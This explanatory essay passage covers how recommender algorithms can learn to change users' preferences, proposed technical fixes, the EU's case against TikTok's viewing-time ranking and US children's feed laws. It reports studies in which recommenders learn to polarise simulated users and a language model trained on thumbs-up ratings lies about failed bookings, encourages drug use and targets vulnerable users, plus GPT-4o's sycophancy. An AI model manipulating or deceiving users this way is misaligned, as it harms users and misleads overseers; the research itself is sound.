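Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this behaviour user tampering and show an algorithm learning it. They simulated a feed with a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source of political articles. Each of five simulated users had a probability of clicking articles from each source. The "strong left" user, for example, started at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for the other two. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user received an article from the opposing side, their probability of clicking articles from their own side rose, up to 0.75.

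The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Every user received 30 recommendations. With left-wing users, the trained policy used roughly the first quarter of these to infer their politics from their responses to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half showed them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user centrist articles, since the simulation offered no way to make that user click more.

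A rough calculation shows how many clicks the policy gained. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from the strong-left user if the user's chance of clicking them stayed the same. Suppose that showing eight right-wing articles first raises that chance to 0.75. Those eight get about 0.8 clicks and the next 22, all left-wing, get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation, basing it on a simplified version of findings about how people react to opposing views. The experiment therefore shows that a standard algorithm will find and use such an effect if it exists, but it can't show how strong the effect is on any real platform.

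Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck to whichever source had done best. It earned similar rewards. They take this as a bad sign, because the algorithm kept settling on tampering even though a less harmful policy was about as good. The result is also slightly encouraging, since it suggests that a platform might lose little by giving up tampering. The comparison is imperfect, though, because about three of the ten random articles would come from the opposing side and polarise the user a little.

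### Short horizons, and how selection lengthens them

The simplest guardrail is to set γ to zero. In the two-step example, the system then shows lessons, because a lesson is more likely than an argument to get the next click. But the user also loses any benefit the system could have provided by planning further ahead.

This restriction can stop working even if nobody removes it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this first with a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating reduces the program's reward by half a point now and increases it by one point in the next round. Always cooperating therefore earns half a point more per round than never cooperating, but a program that learns only from its current reward should never cooperate.

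Programs trained in the ordinary way behaved as expected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each still learned only from its current reward. Selection over a longer period favoured the copies that had helped their own future scores.

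Setting the discount factor γ to zero can also fail without any selection. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a program with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last move, so it usually cooperated after having just cooperated, which made cooperation look more rewarding than it was.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Seeing an article made a simulated user more interested in its topic, and users' loyalty to the site rose or fell depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender only had to predict clicks. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted further and faster. The mix of visitors also changed faster, and typically only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a recommender has to predict fairly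 well before it can benefit from changing its users.

The simulation had drift built in, so the finding is the difference that selection made. Real platforms also select among models. Suppose a company retrains its ranker several times, tries each version for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement. Even if each version predicts only the next click, one that happens to make people keener over the month is more likely to be kept. The year-long holdouts proposed for detecting lasting harm could have the same effect if engineers used them to pick the version with the best retention. This is an inference from simulations, and the size of the effect on a real platform is unknown.

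Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive with context swapping, which rotates the programs through separate copies of the environment so that one program's investment benefits the next program to arrive. On a platform, this would mean moving users between versions every day, which would make long comparisons of those versions impossible. Context swapping mostly worked in the game but did not work well on the simulated news site.

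A short horizon also doesn't prevent accidental influence. If the user's first chance of clicking an argument were 0.55 instead of 0.3, the system would show it to get that click, and the user's taste would change just as much. Even a simple popularity ranking, which has no horizon, can steer people. Lerman cites MusicLab, an experiment in which real participants evaluated songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Popularity varied widely between identical settings, and a song's quality predicted it poorly.

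### Measuring change against a baseline

Another approach is to estimate how a recommender will change its users' preferences and penalise it for the change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what a recommender offered and what users chose. The model infers a user's current preferences and predicts how they will change, so engineers can test a new recommender on simulated users before releasing it.

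The researchers then need to decide which changes count as suspicious. Their two baselines are the user's initial preferences and the way those preferences would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. During training, the recommender gets equal credit for how well its items suit the user's actual, initial and natural preferences.

With just the first baseline, the system in the two-step example shows lessons. Two lessons score 1.0 for the clicks they get and 1.0 for the clicks they would have got from the original user, for a total of 2.0. Two arguments score 1.1 and 0.6 on the same two measures, for a total of 1.7.

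Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences moved towards whatever the feed made convenient to like. Higher numbers mean a better fit:

| Recommender | Actual preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next response only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next response only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
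| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement by moving users to a narrow range of preferences, and the items it chose were worth nothing by the users' original preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved them in the same direction, though less far. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also cut the engagement from reinforcement learning by 30%, to below what the unpenalised short-sighted system achieved. The paper calls this loss slight, though a company that depends on engagement would probably consider it substantial.

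Those results assume exact knowledge of how users change, which no platform has. The penalised recommender still came out ahead when the experiment relied on the model learned from records, but that model greatly overestimated the safety of the unpenalised one. Adding the three measures together, the model's estimate for the unpenalised recommender was 7.17, while its true score was 3.36. The estimate for the penalised one was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. A company using the model to check safety would have got the least accurate estimate for the recommender that most needed checking.

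The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulating users would benefit the recommender, which they say is not true of every real setting. Their method also needs an assumption about how people's choices reflect their preferences, although it still worked when that assumption was moderately wrong.

Choosing a baseline is a harder problem, because it requires a judgement about which changes are good. If the arguments in the two-step example were replaced with a Spanish course that the user finds dull at first and then enjoys, the numbers could stay the same, so the penalty would treat the course and the arguments alike. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a similar case, in which someone becomes interested in politics on their own, but a recommender tied to an old model of their tastes keeps showing them very little political content.

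A random feed isn't neutral either, since it reflects whatever the site holds. If six in ten videos promote gambling, the "natural" user may develop an interest in gambling, and a recommender that steers people towards other things will score lower for doing so. Carroll and colleagues chose random recommendations as a rough stand-in for a person who could see everything available and decide freely, and they acknowledge that the approach will penalise some harmless changes.

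The problem may not have a technical solution. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates later ones at +100. If the system maximises his ratings as he gives them over more than two steps, it will always show him conspiracy theories. Judging everything by his initial preferences prevents this if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the same rule makes the system keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he would otherwise have stopped believing them. Each of the eight objectives the paper compares either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is so cautious that, in many settings, the only acceptable action is to do nothing.

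### No credit for changed preferences

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a training objective meant to work without anyone specifying which preferences are good. Engineers label a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to harm deliberately and hard to say what would be good for it. Users' preferences are a typical example. The objective counts every effect of a recommendation on later rewards except those that come from changing the delicate part.

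Write a for the recommendation under consideration, ā for a default recommendation, and Z for the user's later preferences. The total reward U depends on both the recommendation and the preferences:

ordinary objective = expected U(a, Z after a)

path-specific objective = expected U(a, Z after ā)

The second formula evaluates the recommendation as though the user's preferences had developed under the default. In the two-step example, suppose the default leaves the user's tastes unchanged. Showing an argument first earns 0.3. The best second recommendation for an unchanged user is a lesson, which earns 0.5, so the total is 0.8. Starting with a lesson earns a total of 1.0.

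Unlike a penalty, the path-specific objective gives the system no reason to keep people as they are. If a friend gets the user interested in arguments, the system will detect the new taste and recommend items that match it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent heading for an ice cream. The long way is worth 1 point and the short way is worth 10, but a person beside a river is blocking the short way. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes the person into the river. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way unless the person has already fallen in by accident.

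The researchers then reran the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues 100 times. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the site as something the recommender could legitimately try to increase. Three versions of the method reduced the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy, and each increased training time by less than 15%. The runs also suggest why context swapping had failed. It slowed learning at first, which limited the drift, but later made the recommender more accurate and increased the drift.

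Interests still drifted under the path-specific objective, and they drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues call such an environment unstable and say their method can't guarantee safety in one. In their example, the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them. The system would have no incentive to radicalise the user, but would still do so by showing that content for its immediate appeal.

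The method is also hard to apply to real people. It combines what happens after one recommendation with the preferences a person would have had after another, and no experiment can observe that combination beyond a single step. Engineers therefore need a simulator they trust or strong assumptions about cause and effect. They also have to measure preferences and beliefs at least partly, which Farquhar and colleagues admit can be difficult.

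Someone still has to decide what is delicate. Leaving loyalty unprotected seems reasonable if people return because the service is good, but they also return out of habit. A system that gets no credit for changing tastes could still get credit for making the app harder to stop using. Here too, the system gets no credit for recommending the Spanish course, because the course's benefit comes entirely from changing what the user enjoys.

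### What platforms use and what anyone has measured

How much of this applies to current feeds depends on how many platforms use long-horizon reinforcement learning, and accounts differ. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described optimising for long-term engagement as a growing trend and named YouTube and Meta among the companies leading work on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that Facebook and other large platforms had begun to integrate such systems. But De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, say these methods remain largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. They say this in passing in a tutorial on fairness, without basing it on a survey of platforms. The accounts are compatible if a few large companies use reinforcement learning in parts of their systems and most others don't.

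Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning can differ widely in how far ahead they plan. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recent example from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. It is a generative recommender, which produces the items in a list one after another, much as a language model produces words, and it handled about a quarter of the requests to Kuaishou's apps. Kuaishou tuned it with reinforcement learning, using a reward based largely on the predicted response to each video it generated, so this training does not account for how a user's tastes might change over the coming months. However, Kuaishou judged the system partly by whether people spent more time in the app, and selecting systems this way can favor ones with longer-term effects on users.

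No field study seems to have shown a deployed recommender learning to manipulate its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of such influence had yet to be measured, and the later work described here relies on simulated users or theory. There is better evidence that feeds can change people, including the ten-day experiment on X. But researchers chose the change in that experiment, so it does not show that an algorithm can discover a similar one and use it because it raises engagement.

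The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the right test would be difficult and outsiders couldn't run it. Kasirzadeh and Evans define a system as exploiting user tampering if it makes recommendations that the same training would not have produced without any effect of recommendations on preferences. Researchers can turn off that effect in a simulation but not on a real platform. A platform could approximate the test by randomly assigning users to a short-horizon or long-horizon version for several months, then offering both groups the same items. If their choices differed, the horizon would be the likely cause, though the platform would still have to work out whether the change had produced a net gain in engagement.

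Chatbots trained on users' approval have a similar incentive, and there is slightly more evidence about them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users, played by other language models. It learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such manipulation, it learned to recognise them from cues about their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Adding safety examples to the training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped only partly and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. OpenAI had a milder problem with real users in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model,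 and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A trial with a small group of users had looked positive, although some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the ratings may not have been the only cause, and its account doesn't suggest that the model picked out vulnerable people.

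## The European Commission's case against TikTok's use of viewing time

A recommender can harm people without changing their tastes, by correctly predicting what they will keep watching and supplying more of it, even if they would be better off with less. In preliminary findings on 6 November 2026, the European Commission, the executive branch of the European Union, accused TikTok of running such a feed. It suggested, among other changes, that TikTok stop using viewing time to recommend videos, although YouTube had adopted that signal in 2012 as an improvement on clicks. TikTok disputes the findings.

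### TikTok's scoring formula

TikTok's main feed, For You, plays one video at a time. Each video starts automatically, and the viewer swipes to get the next. The app can record how long a viewer watches each video, even though most viewing doesn't lead to a like or comment.

In *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021), Ben Smith of the New York Times described an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101". TikTok confirmed that it was genuine and said it was meant to explain the algorithm to non-technical staff. It contains a simplified formula:

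score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(play time) × V(play time) + P(play) × V(play)

P is a predicted probability, E(play time) is the expected viewing time, and each V is a weight. Smith says only that the last term indicates that the video was played. Since every video on the feed starts automatically, the term presumably requires some minimum amount of viewing. The article doesn't give the weights. According to the document, TikTok's ultimate goal was more daily users, which it pursued by optimising retention and time spent.

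The document also discusses repetition, but as a business problem, because someone who keeps getting the same kind of video may get bored and close the app. The suggested remedies include a penalty for themes the user has already seen that day and "dispersion", which spreads similar videos out. They target boredom, so they may do little for a viewer who keeps watching distressing videos without getting bored.

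TikTok's help pages now list three groups of signals: interactions, such as likes, shares, follows and whether someone watches a video in full or skips it; information about the video, such as its sounds and hashtags; and information about the user, such as language and location. According to these pages, interactions, which may include time spent watching, generally weigh more than the other two groups for most users. Outsiders can't tell how closely the current formula resembles the one Smith saw.

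### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has two rules specifically for recommenders. Under Article 27, platforms must explain in plain language the main parameters their recommenders use, including which criteria matter most and why. They don't have to publish weights, so a general statement that interactions count for more than location partly meets the requirement.

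Article 38 applies only to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. TikTok lets European users turn off personalisation and see popular videos instead. That feed can't draw on a user's own viewing history, but TikTok could still pick the popular videos by how long other users watched them.

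The case over the For You feed depends on broader duties. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and mitigate systemic risks to minors. The same articles cover serious harm to anyone's physical or mental well-being. Safeguards must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and Article 35 gives adapting a recommender as one example. Article 28 separately requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors, and in July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on how to provide it.

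None of these articles forbids the use of viewing time. The Commission has to show that TikTok assessed the risks badly or failed to reduce them enough. TikTok could therefore argue that it can reduce them while still using viewing time.

### From addictive design to the algorithm

The Commission opened formal proceedings on 19 February 2024. According to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026), the proceedings covered addictive design, "rabbit holes", children who misstate their age, the safety of minors, researchers' access to public data, and advertising transparency. The advertising part ended in December 2025, when TikTok made binding commitments. The Commission issued preliminary findings on data access against TikTok and Meta in October 2025.

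The findings on addictive design, issued on 6 February 2026, covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and its screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender, but didn't specify how the recommender should change. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

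On 24 July the European Commission sent TikTok further findings about who can see what minors post, according to *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. TikTok could recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds with public accounts to any other user, and the Commission wanted it to keep minors' videos out of other people's For You feeds.

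The Commission made similar accusations against Meta. In April 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram, and in July it told the company to change the "addictive design" of both services, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026).

The November findings against TikTok concern what the feed shows people once it has data on their interests. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026), officials told reporters that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender and that, to their knowledge, no regulator elsewhere had either.

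### Why the Commission objects to repeated exposure

According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about topics such as sadness, isolation or body image. If someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about losing weight, the system treats this as a sign of interest. The Commission believes that repeated exposure to such content can increase anxiety, lower self-esteem and worsen existing eating disorders.

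Investigators deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. One "what I eat in a day" video may be harmless, but officials told reporters that hundreds or thousands in a row harm people's mental well-being. Removing individual videos would therefore not solve the problem the officials describe.

A simple calculation shows how such a loop could work. Suppose 5% of the videos on a new account are about dieting, and the user watches each of them for twice as long as other videos. If x is the share of videos about dieting, their share of viewing time is 2x/(1 + x). If the system then gives dieting that share of the next batch, the odds x/(1 − x) double each time:

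| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos about dieting | 5% | 10% | 17% | 30% | 46% | 63% |

Suppose the user then taps "not interested" and the system cuts the odds of showing a dieting video to a quarter of what they were. If the user still lingers on the dieting videos that remain, they make up 63% of the feed again after two more batches. If the feed is instead reset to its original mix, returning to 63% takes five batches. Real feeds also try out new topics and limit repetition, so the share would not rise this smoothly. But the calculation shows how a single correction can wear off if the system keeps learning from viewing time.

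The Commission says this happens on TikTok. Its officials told reporters that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, that "not interested" stops working after a while, and that TikTok's dispersion measures are ineffective. The Commission's explanation is that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something, according to *TikTok's algorithms deemed dangerous to mental health of EU users* (2026), an account of the press release by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Mozilla's experiment found a similar weakness on YouTube, where "not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations.

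TikTok probably has good evidence on whether its dispersion measures work. It once kept about 10% of users as a control group without a feature meant to reduce repetitive content, according to an internal review described in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026). Comparing that group with everyone else would show how much the feature reduced repetition at the time.

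Outside researchers can't yet check the Commission's evidence, though TikTok can examine it in the case file. Martin reported that officials obtained TikTok's own files and reviewed about 20,000 videos, with help from mental health professionals and specialists in system design. They kept their test methods secret so that platforms could not game them, and the Commission's public summary doesn't say how repetitive the feeds were.

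### The suggested changes and TikTok's reply

The Commission gave four examples of changes to the For You feed:

- Rely more on what users explicitly say they want.
- Disable viewing time as an indicator for recommending content.
- Make user controls easier to find and use.
- Test the algorithm regularly.

In a statement to Reuters quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, TikTok said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" claims that distorted the platform's architecture. It also said that it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. TikTok did not specify in the statement which claims it considers inaccurate. It could settle whether viewing time outweighs "not interested" with data from its own experiments, and it may do so in its confidential reply.

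TikTok can now respond in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. TikTok could also offer commitments, as it did over advertising. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, according to Stokel-Walker, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. The fine must be proportionate to the infringement and could be far smaller. The law sets no deadline for a decision.

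### What independent audits have found

Most outside audits of TikTok use "sock puppets", accounts that researchers operate according to a script. For *Inside TikTok's Algorithm* (2021), the Wall Street Journal assigned interests to more than 100 automated accounts, which signaled those interests only by lingering on some videos or rewatching them. One account lingered on sad videos. After it had watched 224 videos, in about 36 minutes, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression.

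This is direct evidence that, in 2021, viewing time alone could produce a rabbit hole. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than a bot. That is a fair criticism of the 93% figure, because someone who also lingers on football and cooking would give the system other things to recommend. But a distressed teenager may behave more like the bot than an average user does.

Amnesty International's *Driven into Darkness* (2023) used accounts that posed as 13-year-olds. After five or six hours, almost half the videos on accounts that had shown an interest in mental health were about that subject and potentially harmful, about ten times as many as on accounts that had not. The comparison group makes the result more informative, but the researchers judged which videos were "potentially harmful", and Amnesty was campaigning for restrictions on TikTok.

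TikTok's feed also amplifies subjects that aren't distressing. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues gave bots a range of interests and found that the feed amplified all of them, usually within the first 200 videos, though the strength varied by topic. The same process can therefore lead one person into a rabbit hole about depression and help another find woodworking videos, so restricting it would affect both.

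*An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) suggests that viewing time is not always the dominant signal. It compared pairs of accounts that differed in one kind of behaviour. Following accounts changed recommendations most, liking videos came second, and how much of each video the account watched came third. This suggests that a feed without viewing time would still have strong signals from people who like and follow. It doesn't contradict the Commission, since a user produces many viewing times for every follow, and small effects can add up.

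The feeds of real users also look less extreme than those of bots programmed to pursue a single interest. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used viewing records donated by 347 people and attributed only 30% to 50% of the first thousand recommendations to what the person had done before. But that figure is an average across all topics and could hide a few people whose feeds were mostly about one distressing subject.

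*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared the feeds of 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. Those with eating disorders received 335% more dieting videos and 4,343% more videos that the researchers classed as toxic eating-disorder content. The second percentage is so large partly because people without eating disorders see very little of that content. The study didn't assign people to feeds, so it can't separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of people looking for such videos themselves.

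These results may also go out of date quickly. Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet studies in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025). They had to adapt the methods because the platform and its content had changed, and they found that the original results often held only for a short time. An audit from 2021 therefore can't establish what TikTok did in 2026, so the Commission will need its own recent tests.

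The audits are good evidence that TikTok's feed can concentrate on a distressing theme, but weaker evidence about how often this happens to real people. They don't measure how much harm the concentration causes, because sock puppet accounts have no real users whose mental health could be measured, and the eating-disorder study compared people who already differed. Researchers could measure the harm by reducing repetition in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of participants. Deliberately showing vulnerable people more distressing videos would be unethical.

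### What a ban on viewing time would have to cover

"Disable viewing time" could mean several things, because viewing time can be an input, a training label or a term in the ranking score. Engineers can also use it to choose between versions of the whole system.

If TikTok removed only viewing time from the model's inputs, it could still predict play time from a person's likes, location and age, and rank videos by the result. Someone who lingers on dieting videos would no longer get more of them for that reason, but the feed would still favour the videos that similar people watch longest. If TikTok stopped predicting play time but kept viewing time as an input, long viewing of dieting videos could still lead a model to predict likes for similar ones. The Commission objects that the system treats watching as a sign of interest, so its reasoning requires TikTok to remove at least the viewing-time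 inputs. To stop the feed from favouring videos for their predicted play time, TikTok would also have to stop training models to predict it.

The definition of viewing time also matters, as an invented example with the 2021 formula shows. A user lingers on dieting videos but has just tapped "not interested" on one, which takes 1 point off similar videos. The weights are 20 for a like, 30 for a comment, 0.1 for each second watched and 1 for a "play", defined here as watching for at least ten seconds.

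| Prediction | Dieting video | Guitar lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Probability of a comment | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Expected play time, in seconds | 40 | 15 |
| Probability of a play | 0.9 | 0.5 |

These are the scores under three versions of the formula:

| Version | Dieting video | Guitar lesson |
|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 5.45 − 1 = 4.45 | 3.75 |
| No play-time term | 1.45 − 1 = 0.45 | 2.25 |
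| No play-time term, weight on a play raised to 6 | 5.95 − 1 = 4.95 | 4.75 |

Removing the play-time term puts the guitar lesson first. But if the company then adjusts the remaining weights to keep people watching, a yes-or-no forecast can have the same effect as the play-time term did, and the dieting video returns to the top.

More generally, if T is viewing time in whole seconds, then:

expected T = P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + P(T > 2) + …

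A platform could calculate someone's expected viewing time from enough predictions of whether they will still be watching at a given second. A useful ban on using viewing time would also have to cover skips, completions, replays and anything else calculated from how long a video stayed on the screen.

### What passive viewers would still reveal

Many people watch without liking, commenting or following. They would still reveal their language, approximate location, device and when they open the app. They may also search, open the comments or visit a creator's profile. These signals could partly replace viewing time. Opening the comments, for example, takes little effort and probably happens more often on videos that people watch for a long time.

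The app can't avoid receiving some information about viewing time, because it has to detect each swipe to play the next video. The time between two successive swipes is how long the video stayed on the screen. A ban would therefore restrict how TikTok uses this information, since TikTok could not stop collecting it without changing how the feed works.

Ignoring viewing time would make it harder for users to reject videos. Someone who swipes away from a dieting video after one second is rejecting it with almost no effort. If the system ignores that swipe, the user has to find a button, which few people do, according to platform staff at the Partnership on AI workshop. A compromise would let TikTok use quick skips to show less of something but not long views to show more. This would still promote whatever the user lingers on, because ranking is relative and lowering everything the user skips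 raises the rest.

The Commission's first suggestion, relying more on explicit preferences, could also conflict with its second. TikTok could ask a sample of viewers what they want and predict everyone else's answers, as Meta does. But Meta's survey models draw heavily on behaviour, and without viewing time the predictions would probably be less accurate for people who rarely do more than watch. The Commission could allow TikTok to use viewing time only for predicting survey answers, though this would make compliance harder to check.

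Likes and searches can also form a loop. In the earlier calculation, disabling viewing time keeps dieting at 5% of the feed only if the remaining signals are no stronger for dieting than for other topics. If the user is also twice as likely to like dieting videos, and the system allocates videos by likes, the share rises exactly as it did with viewing time. Someone with an eating disorder may search for extreme dieting videos and say that they want more. Limiting how many similar videos can appear in a row would address this case more directly than banning the use of viewing time, but TikTok would have to identify the theme, and the limit would need to be stricter than its current dispersion measures.

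### How regulators could test compliance

Researchers could test whether TikTok still uses viewing time by setting up pairs of new accounts with the same location, settings and likes. One account in each pair would linger on dieting videos and skip everything else, and the other would linger on videos chosen at random. If TikTok no longer used viewing time, dieting would take up about the same share of both feeds. Researchers would need to compare the accounts after the same number of videos, because an account that lingers more is shown fewer videos in an hour.

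Identical accounts also receive different videos by chance. If the share of dieting videos has a standard deviation of five percentage points across accounts, researchers need about 100 accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. They should also spread the accounts across TikTok's own experiments. According to Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges*, the state claims in a lawsuit that TikTok gave some users a refresh control that did nothing. A test with only a few accounts could miss a control like this.

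This design can detect whether TikTok uses viewing time as an input, but not whether it uses viewing time as a training label. If a model predicts play time from only the video and the user's country, both accounts in a pair will get the same gripping videos and TikTok will pass the test. Checking the labels requires access to the training code and data, and the Act allows the Commission to order a very large platform to provide access to its databases and algorithms. Inspectors would also need to check that TikTok had retrained its models, since deleting the viewing-time column doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

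Officials said they did not need the exact algorithm to reach their preliminary findings. That is plausible, because they only had to show that repetition occurs and that the safeguards don't stop it. Enforcing a ban on using viewing time would require them to look inside the system.

### A proposed rule for children's feeds

The Commission has also proposed a weaker legal restriction. Its KIDS Act, presented on 17 September 2026, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. Galissaire explains that the proposal's safety requirements would apply unless a provider had established that the user was over 18. Fines could again reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on the proposal.

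TikTok could comply with a rule against relying "solely" on engagement without changing the order of videos. In the guitar example, the dieting video leads by 1.70 points before the user taps anything. Suppose TikTok adds the predicted answer to a survey question with a weight of 0.01, and the prediction is 0.2 for the dieting video and 0.8 for the guitar lesson. The lead shrinks by only 0.006 points, so the dieting video still ranks first. To have much effect, the rule would need a minimum weight for explicit preferences or a test of whether they change what children see.

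According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), a committee of the European Parliament went further in 2025, calling for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors and strict limits on profiling them, so that platforms could not select content by tracking behaviour. These rules would be harder to satisfy with a token weight, but they would also prevent a platform from learning from a quick skip that a child doesn't want to see something.

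## American limits on personal data in children's feeds

The European Commission suggested that TikTok stop using one signal. New York and California have passed laws that go further for children. Without a parent's consent, a platform may not rank posts by most of what it knows about a child. A company could not comply by using likes or completed videos instead of viewing time, because the laws cover nearly all personal data. They also cover bookmarks and survey answers, which many critics of engagement ranking want platforms to use more.

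### What makes a feed "addictive"

New York enacted the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act in 2024, and it takes effect on January 25, 2027. The law doesn't require proof that a feed is addictive. Under the definition in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1500*, a feed counts as addictive if it shows several pieces of media that users made or shared, and the service selects or orders them at least "in part" using information associated with the viewer or the viewer's device. A company therefore can't comply by giving personal data a tiny weight, as it could under the European proposal against relying "solely" on engagement.

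The definition has eight exceptions, which a platform can combine:

- Information that is not persistently associated with the user or device and does not concern past interactions with other people's posts.
- Privacy and accessibility settings that the user chose, and technical information about the device.
- Specific posts the user asked for, and posts from accounts, pages or groups the user subscribes to.
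- The user's express requests to block such posts or to move them up or down.
- Direct and private messages.
- Results of a specific search.
- The next item in an existing sequence from the same source.
- Ranking that is necessary to comply with the law itself.

The exceptions for subscriptions and requests apply only if the platform doesn't also use other personal information to order the posts.

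California's SB 976, also from 2024, has a very similar definition. According to Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5*, it expressly includes information the user provides, so a platform can't argue that a form the child filled in is different from behaviour it observed. According to Counsel Stack, the law excludes services where users interact only through purchases or consumer reviews, and feeds mainly for cloud storage.

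Under the New York attorney general's final rules, released in July 2026, the state law covers a platform only if people spend at least 20% of their time on it in such feeds, measured over six months. The rules also exempt smaller services, but law firms describe the exemption differently. Hunton's *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act* says a platform is exempt if it has fewer than five million monthly users or fewer than 20,000 who are minors, unless minors are its main audience. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes Rules For The SAFE For Kids Act* says reaching either number is enough for the law to cover a platform. A service with six million users and 5,000 minors would be exempt on the first reading but not on the second.

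### Ranking a 14-year-old's feed

Suppose a 14-year-old in New York uses a video app, follows some friends and a guitar teacher, and has no parental consent for a personalised feed. The table applies the statute's wording to signals the app might have. Courts have not yet tested these readings.

| Signal | Could it rank her feed? |
|---|---|
| Posts from accounts she follows, newest first | Yes |
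| Her request to put one friend's posts at the top | Yes |
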